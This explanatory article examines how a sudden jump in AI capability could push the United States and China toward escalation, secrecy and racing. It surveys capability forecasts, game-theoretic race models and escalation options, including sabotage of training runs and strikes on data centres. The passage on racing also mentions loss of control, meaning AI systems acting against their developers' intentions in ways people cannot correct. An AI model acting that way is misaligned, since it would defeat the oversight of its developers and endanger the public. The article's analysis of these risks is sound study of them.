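# How a rapid jump in AI capability could drive escalation, secrecy and racing between great powers

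## What a capability jump is and why it might unsettle great powers

A capability jump is a rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is fast relative to the time governments and rivals need to respond. Scholars of war and diplomacy worry about such jumps because military and economic strength may come to depend on AI. If one country's systems improved suddenly, its rivals might fear that they would soon be powerless against it, and might act on that fear before they knew whether it was justified. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, which lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons.

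The speed in that definition is relative to how fast a government responds. Albert Einstein wrote to the American president about an atomic bomb in 1939, but the United States began a full-scale effort only in December 1941, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recounts in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). For a government that slow, an advance that took eighteen months would count as a jump. But governments can also move faster. In the spring of 2020, Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks of recognizing the threat from the pandemic. A smaller, recent advance is Mythos, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic that found software vulnerabilities earlier searches had missed. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes its release as a glimpse of the growing stakes between the United States and China.

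### The basic terms

To train an AI model, computers adjust billions of numbers over and over until the model does its tasks well. Compute is the computing power this takes, and it comes from specialised chips in vast data centres, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the AI investment plans of the Chinese firm Alibaba at over $53 billion across three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone, roughly nine times as much per firm per year.

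Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief who copied the weights of a system that took a year to build would need only enough chips to run it. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current system. If an American laboratory has a system in January that a Chinese laboratory could not match until July, the American lead is six months. If spies copied the weights for the Chinese laboratory in February, most of that lead would be lost.

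Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. For example, a single system could keep a company's books, write its software and draft its contracts as well as the staff do. Definitions differ in how much they require. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, set a far stricter test in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), under which AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence for the research organisation RAND, also requires that the system be able to improve itself.

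Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few writers already maintain that AGI has arrived, while on the commission's test nobody could announce it until a machine had outdone every expert in every field. Two governments could therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether anyone had won the race. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND go further in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* and call the threshold "potentially unknowable".

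Superintelligence goes beyond AGI to mean AI far more capable than humans in every strategically important field. An example would be a system that could design weapons, break into protected networks and direct a country's research better than any human organisation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

### From Good's machine to a new Manhattan Project

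The expectation that AI might improve suddenly rather than steadily goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not involve rival states, but he did write that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy, and that this takes time no matter how intelligent the source of the ideas is.

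The philosopher Nick Bostrom linked an intelligence explosion to power in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as superiority great enough for "complete world domination". It is doubtful that history offers an example. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's record of an online reading group she ran on the book, shows members considering the American atomic monopoly after 1945 as a candidate. One argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its few weapons and built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

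In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would command the equivalent of a trillion dollars, which by his reckoning would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would give it the equivalent of ten trillion, a modest fraction of world output. Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless the change came very fast and took most of the world by surprise. In that case the value of different resources could shift abruptly, and a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. He thought this not too likely, but his argument explains why so much of the later debate focuses on suddenness, since a slow rise gives everyone else time to adjust.

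Aschenbrenner used the idea to forecast what governments would do. He argued that a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war, so no American administration would leave the matter to start-ups. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His reasons were that private firms cannot keep out Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command such a weapon, and that somebody must have the authority to make hard safety decisions quickly. He offered this mainly as a prediction. The blogger Dubach reported in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) that, by May 2026, most of the technical forecasts he had checked were on course, but there had been no merger,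 no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. Some of the deadlines have yet to pass.

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the USCC made a similar project its first recommendation to Congress, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed two measures, neither of which concerns safety. Congress would authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give items needed for AI development a "DX Rating", which requires American suppliers to prioritize those orders. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Two months later, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman answered in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it gives rivals reason to attack the project or steal from it.

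### Three pressures

According to the literature, a jump would pressure governments and laboratories to act before a rival grows stronger (escalation), hide what they have (secrecy), and move faster with less care (racing). A hypothetical case shows how a single discovery could produce all three.

In March a laboratory in California finds a training method that lets its AI do most of its researchers' work, and the laboratory's progress triples. The directors tell only a handful of officials in Washington, because the method fits on a page and a competitor could use it within weeks. The safety team asks for three months to find out whether the new system behaves as intended. The directors grant two weeks because they believe a laboratory in Hangzhou is at most six months behind. Chinese intelligence officers notice that the Californians have stopped publishing and are buying every chip they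 can get, but they cannot tell whether progress has tripled or risen a hundredfold. Some of their superiors want to steal the system's weights, and others want to disable the data centre while China is still strong enough to get away with it.

Nobody in this story wants a war, but the Chinese officials are tempted to strike because of what they believe about the future. Mueller holds that such beliefs matter more for stability than the real state of the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog essay on a widely read scenario, says that a country three months behind the leader might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. The leader would have reason to use its advantage before it faded.

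Estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict "vary dramatically", according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could calm such fears. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI would not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or shield itself from one, so coming second would be less bad than many suppose. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

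States have an obvious reason to keep their AI work secret, which is to prevent theft, but secrecy also creates risks for them. Rivals cannot count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so each side has to guess and may guess high. The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments misjudge one another, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. The security measures that keep spies out would also probably concentrate a state's AI work in a few places, and Katzke and Futerman point out that this would leave it more exposed to a single military attack.

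Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Kreps, fears the speed itself. He argues that competing companies already cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as systems become more powerful. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, describes the same dilemma. In his scenario, officials see warning signs in their newest system and consider delaying the next training run by three months, then learn that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. A long lead would give them time for the delay, but a single theft could eliminate that lead. Haste could lead to loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. Rendall and colleagues count this as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have.

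### From export controls to war

Escalation in this setting covers a good deal more than fighting. At the mild end are export controls, which deny a rival the chips it needs. Chan testified that American controls, together with a shortage of capital, hold back Chinese laboratories. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe the harsher steps in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025):

- Espionage, in which intelligence agencies quietly learn the details of a rival's projects.
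- Covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
- Overt cyberattack, for example on the cooling system of a data centre or on a power plant nearby.
- Physical strikes on data centres, which the three authors consider probably unnecessary.
- Broader hostilities, in which states threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

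Mueller's list of targets also includes chip factories and people, since an attacker might threaten or assassinate researchers. He thinks the response to an attack will depend on how destructive and outrageous it is and how clearly the victim can tell who did it. Sabotage of a training run can be harder to recognize as an attack than a missile strike, because it may look like an engineering failure.

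Several of these acts have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In August, CNAS published a suggestion that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to reaching AGI first. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, says the idea was widely criticised as reckless.

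Strikes of that kind would be preventive. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by bombing a half-built data centre because of what it might produce in two years. A pre-emptive attack answers a blow that the attacker thinks is imminent, for example by hitting a missile base whose crews are preparing to launch. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal and that merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the terms, and *The Manhattan Trap* uses "preemptive" for strikes on a project that has attacked nobody. A capability jump would make the distinction harder to maintain in practice, because officials who expected a rival to pass from parity to dominance within weeks would be considering a preventive attack with about as little time to think as pre-emption allows.

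### Who the actors are in late 2026

In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet's Google build the most advanced systems, and President Donald Trump proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Mueller suggests that it might be content to follow closely, copy American advances and put them to use sooner than the United States does. A government with that plan would have reason to spy on American developers but not to sabotage them, because sabotage would slow the advances it hoped to copy. Taiwan matters to both sides because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the dispute over its status could already lead them to war.

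No state has yet gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, so the evidence on how governments would behave if one did is mostly indirect. It comes from forecasts of how fast a jump could be, formal models of racing and preventive war, proposals for deterrence, the history of earlier military technologies, written scenarios, and games and crisis exercises. The most direct evidence is what laboratories and governments did in 2025 and 2026 as their systems grew stronger.

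## Forecasts of how sudden the jump could be

Any scenario or exercise about an AI race has to assume how fast the jump happens. A common starting point is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released in April 2025. In it, an American laboratory automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The group also published the forecasts behind those dates, including one of when AI will take over the coding work in AI research and another of how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

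### From task length to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A company with such a system could use 5 per cent of its compute to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extends a trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation nonprofit METR, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic instead required success on 80 per cent of attempts, which gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.

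They then had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic guessed six weeks, and Lifland guessed ten years, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes a little over sixteen doublings, or about six years at their central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. But Lifland also gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, because a person who can manage a one-month project can nearly manage a two-month one. On that assumption, the same doublings take about three years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The model also assumes that AI speeds up research along the way, which shortens the forecast further.

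The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks with objective scores. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about three and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace.

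Lifland's and Jurkovic's median dates from these methods were 2027 or 2028. After allowing for influences outside the models, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch said 2033. The scenario's date of March 2027 was therefore earlier than every contributor's overall median, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years.

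### From coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland took the March 2027 date as given and estimated what would follow. They held the supply of chips fixed, so all progress had to come from better software. For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that time by a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

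| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Simulated time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but is faster and runs in many copies | 25 | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | about 2 months |
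| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | |

Humans would need about 48 months for the first step, for example. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during that step and is roughly 11 midway. Dividing 48 months by 11 gives a little over four months.

The multipliers come from guesses and very small surveys. A superhuman coder would write code perhaps a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore listed ways in which unlimited coding labour could get more out of the same chips. Giving the most urgent project all the chips for a while might speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times, and catching bugs before they ruin a run might speed it up by a further 1.2 to 2 times. Multiplying the estimates for these and a few other items gave 5.8, and they chose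 5 as the multiplier.

For the superhuman AI researcher, the same kind of list gave a multiplier of 417, which they thought too high. They tried two other routes:

- Workers who think thirty times faster have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. From a poll of six safety researchers, adjusted by guesswork, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would cut the thirtyfold gain to about seven. They then multiplied by 3 for the larger number of workers and by 2.5 for their higher quality, and took something off because copies of one system share its blind spots. The result was 26.
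- Five current or former employees of AI companies had estimated how much faster progress would be with thirty fast copies of each colleague. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times. After adjustments, including the same 2.5 for quality, the result was 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the factor of 2.5 in both comes from the same survey of eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

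The later steps depend on the feedback that Good described. Rendall and colleagues say it could happen in software, chip design and chip production. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only software, because a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost immediately but needs far longer to mass-produce a better chip.

Feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Kokotajlo and Lifland express the balance between these two effects as *r*, the number of times AI researchers' productivity doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on AI doubles. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling of productivity takes less time than the last. If it is less than 1, each takes longer, so the acceleration does not last.

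Their main estimate of *r* was about 4. They assumed that the field would have done ten years of research (at the 2025 pace) by the time AI matched a laboratory's median researcher, and that humans alone would need five more years to bring AI up to the level of the best researcher. Total effort would then rise by half, from 10 years to 15, while productivity rose about fivefold. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so effort would have to rise by half twice over, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of the 19 years shown in the table. If the five years were really ten, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. For the last step, their 80 per cent range for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

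### Objections about compute and curves

Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, argues that chips limit experiments more than ideas do. In the scenario, the leading laboratory runs 200,000 superhuman coders in March 2027, which by the reviewer's count leaves only 25 advanced chips per coder for experiments. Results from small experiments often fail to hold at larger scale, so a laboratory may have to test an idea at ten or twelve sizes before using it. The reviewer would rather have a sixth as many coders and a fifth more chips for experiments, and expects a superhuman coder to speed up research by 1.2 to 3 times instead of 5.

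Evidence on how much extra compute would speed up research is thin and inconsistent. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite polls in which researchers said ten times more compute would make them at most about twice as fast. The review quotes Sholto Douglas, formerly of Google DeepMind, who thought the same increase might make the company's Gemini programme five times faster. If Douglas is right and the relationship also holds in reverse, workers who think thirty times faster would make research a little under three times faster, rather than the seven times in the forecast.

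In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that a single slow step can hold back the whole process. Rendall and colleagues rank his case among the strongest sceptical arguments.

Other critics objected to the curves in the timelines forecast. Inference Magazine calculated that the accelerating version took AI from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months within 2026, and called the reasoning behind it a weak basis for such a large conclusion. After a long critique by the blogger titotal, the forecasters conceded that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of their model (AI Futures Notes, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*). By May 2025, Lifland had also found that correcting the model in response to feedback moved his medians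 to 2029 and 2030.

### How the forecasters changed their dates

When the AI 2027 scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and put his new estimate at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland had moved his to 2035.

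A month later the group replaced both of its models. With Lifland's central settings, one of the old models had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the length of tasks AI could complete grew ever faster. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI would speed up research. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a programming error had exaggerated the interim gains. Another year came from accounting for limits on compute for experiments, which Inference Magazine had stressed. The rest came from slower expected growth in chips and staff and from smaller changes.

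An explosion was also less certain in the new model. In the old one, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each took 1.2 times as long if only the AI's judgement about which experiments to run improved. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) would take about 17 months at the old ratio and 45 months at the new one. But doublings still got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and a growing supply of chips could speed up the slower cases.

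In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened its forecasts again, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By late summer, the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also acknowledged that it had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

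The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a measurement at Anthropic.

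### What METR measured in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4 per cent.

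The figure that did most to change the forecast is one estimate for one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

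Anthropic's own data support similar forecasts. The company has shared a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the graph and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. They got mid-2028 by fitting an exponential curve to reported gains in researchers' productivity, and February 2027 from their full model, using only runs that matched METR's estimate. Much of this evidence comes from the same company, so the agreement among the methods should carry less weight than agreement among independent sources would.

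Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that the acceleration will continue.

METR's time horizons have also grown faster than before. METR (2026) confirmed in January that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons would grow roughly tenfold in a year. If the trend held, by late 2027 models would complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, half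 the time. That is very fast, but far below the accelerating curve that Inference Magazine criticised, which had AI managing projects of more than two years by the end of 2026 at a stricter success rate.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

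It is unclear whether the tasks resemble research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so laboratories can train models by trial and error. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

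Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The comparison used the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete, at an 80 per cent success rate. Estimates derived from METR's trend were 33 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were above 110. An overestimate of 33 times is five doublings, which would delay a forecast by about eighteen months if AI improved as quickly on real work as on benchmarks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

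Larger groups of forecasters have given later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of all occupations, though the two questions describe almost the same thing. Combined forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, which the AI Futures Project cited in December 2025, gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Both the survey and these forecasts came before METR's findings at Anthropic.

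A jump that comes late could still be fast. More than half of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Kokotajlo has suggested that a later start might even make the jump faster, because the world would have far more chips by then.

### What a lead would be worth

The multiplier matters to rival states because it determines how much progress a lead in time represents. In AI 2027, research by September 2027 runs about fifty times faster than it did in 2025. If two laboratories follow the same path two months apart, and the leader has worked at that speed for those two months, it is ahead by 100 months of progress at the 2025 pace, or more than eight years. At the present multiplier of 1.7, a two-month lead represents only 3.4 months of progress.

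If the follower had no speed-up of its own and stole nothing, it would need the same 100 months to catch up with the leader's current system. With a multiplier of 10, it would need ten months. With a multiplier of 50, it would need two, so it would be as far behind in time as before, even though the capability gap had become enormous. If spies copied the leader's weights halfway through, the follower would immediately gain 50 months of progress, along with the automated researchers that made it possible.

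The calculation also covers only AI software, so factories would not produce missiles or submarines fifty times faster, at least at first. Inference Magazine doubts that multipliers will become so large soon, or that a lead in AI would let one country dominate the rest, but it grants that the belief in such dominance could be enough to start an arms race.

Estimates of the real gap between the United States and China are rough. In its late-summer update, the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. AI 2027 had predicted about six months. The group also considered 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI compute, but said it did not have a good sense of the true figure.

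How much China could do with 12 per cent of the world's AI compute depends on who controls it. In the scenario, a single Chinese data centre holds 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American laboratory has. Without a merger, several Chinese companies have to share the country's compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40 per cent of their normal speed. If that also held for automated research, a Chinese laboratory with equally good AI and a tenth of the leader's chips would have a research speed multiplier of 20 when the leader had 50, and would need five months to make the progress the leader made in two. It could shorten that time by stealing models or training on their outputs.

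If AI progress became 1.7 times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal about a year of progress at the old pace, and at 50 times as fast it would equal 29 years. The seven-month figure comes from comparing models that outsiders can test, and the gap between laboratories' internal systems could be larger or smaller.

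## Formal models of when racing pays

Whether a lead is worth racing for depends on what it takes to get it and on what the rival does in the meantime. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, in which each side's best move depends on the other's. A modeller gives each player some options and a payoff for every outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for the player. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own, though the outcome may still be bad for everyone.

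### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

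A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety, *s*, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each extra win is worth *s* times the team's enmity, *e*. But with *n* teams, it would already have won one time in *n*, and those wins are now more dangerous. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *se*/µ = 1/*n*. Its safety is therefore µ/(*en*), up to a limit of 1.

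With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. The probability of disaster is therefore 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas with µ set to 2, so skill counts for more than cutting corners.

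| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result, and with only one rival it probably would not. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it would rarely win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the second-best team knows how much safety it must give up to win. The leader has to lower its own safety until the second team no longer gains by overtaking it, which happens when the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by the teams' enmity. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and one 0.1 ahead has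 a 90 per cent chance.

Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. With µ and enmity both at 0.5, for example, two teams have a 67 per cent chance of disaster if everything is public and 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that secrecy makes restraint harder. They model two firms that can change speed at any time and share a risk of disaster whenever the better system gets ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, while at levels in between, either outcome can last. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to race.

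The two results are compatible. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot use information to respond to cheating. A team is more likely to cut corners if it knows a rival is close, but more likely to show restraint if it knows the rival is keeping its word. Unfortunately, an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has paused will probably also learn how far it had got.

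### RAND's threshold

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice between speed and caution using four numbers. In their model, two countries each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less priority to safety, and exactly one of them builds AGI first.

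- *A* is the value of being first.
- *B* is the value of being second, which comes from adopting the AGI that the other country built.
- *x* is the probability that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

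If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. When the rival stays at the baseline, a country can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* if it also stays there and (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* if it accelerates. Accelerating is therefore the better choice if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. Both countries will bear the cost *c* whatever the first country does, so the cost doesn't affect that country's choice. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from *x* to one half, so it is always the better choice.

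For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the outcome depends on whether *c* is above or below 24.

| Expected payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| A country that accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| A country that stays at baseline alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when mutual caution would have given them 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 40, a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers caution too, because it gets 60 instead of the 44 it would get by accelerating. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would get −4 instead of 20. This is a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what each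 country expects the other to do.

In this example, a country should choose caution only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will. This threshold is 24 divided by *c*, so if *c* were 100, the country would need to be only 24 per cent sure. The countries therefore need less trust in each other when the technology is more frightening, as long as it frightens both of them.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is *p*, and meanwhile both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. For example, at the earlier cost of 10, which leads to a race when there is only a single round, each round might be worth 5 to each country if both are cautious, 4 to each if both accelerate, and 7 to one that accelerates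 alone. If *p* is 0.9, so that AGI is ten rounds away on average, lasting caution is worth 105 to each country and cheating is worth about 91. The threat therefore deters cheating, provided each country can detect it.

### Sabotage, wonder weapons and shared danger

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, gives the United States and China harsher options. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

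Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible), then repeated rounds, then pre-emptive strikes. He finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help players cooperate. Repetition supports cooperation only when players care about later rounds, and a weapon that settled the contest would leave the loser no chance to punish the winner.

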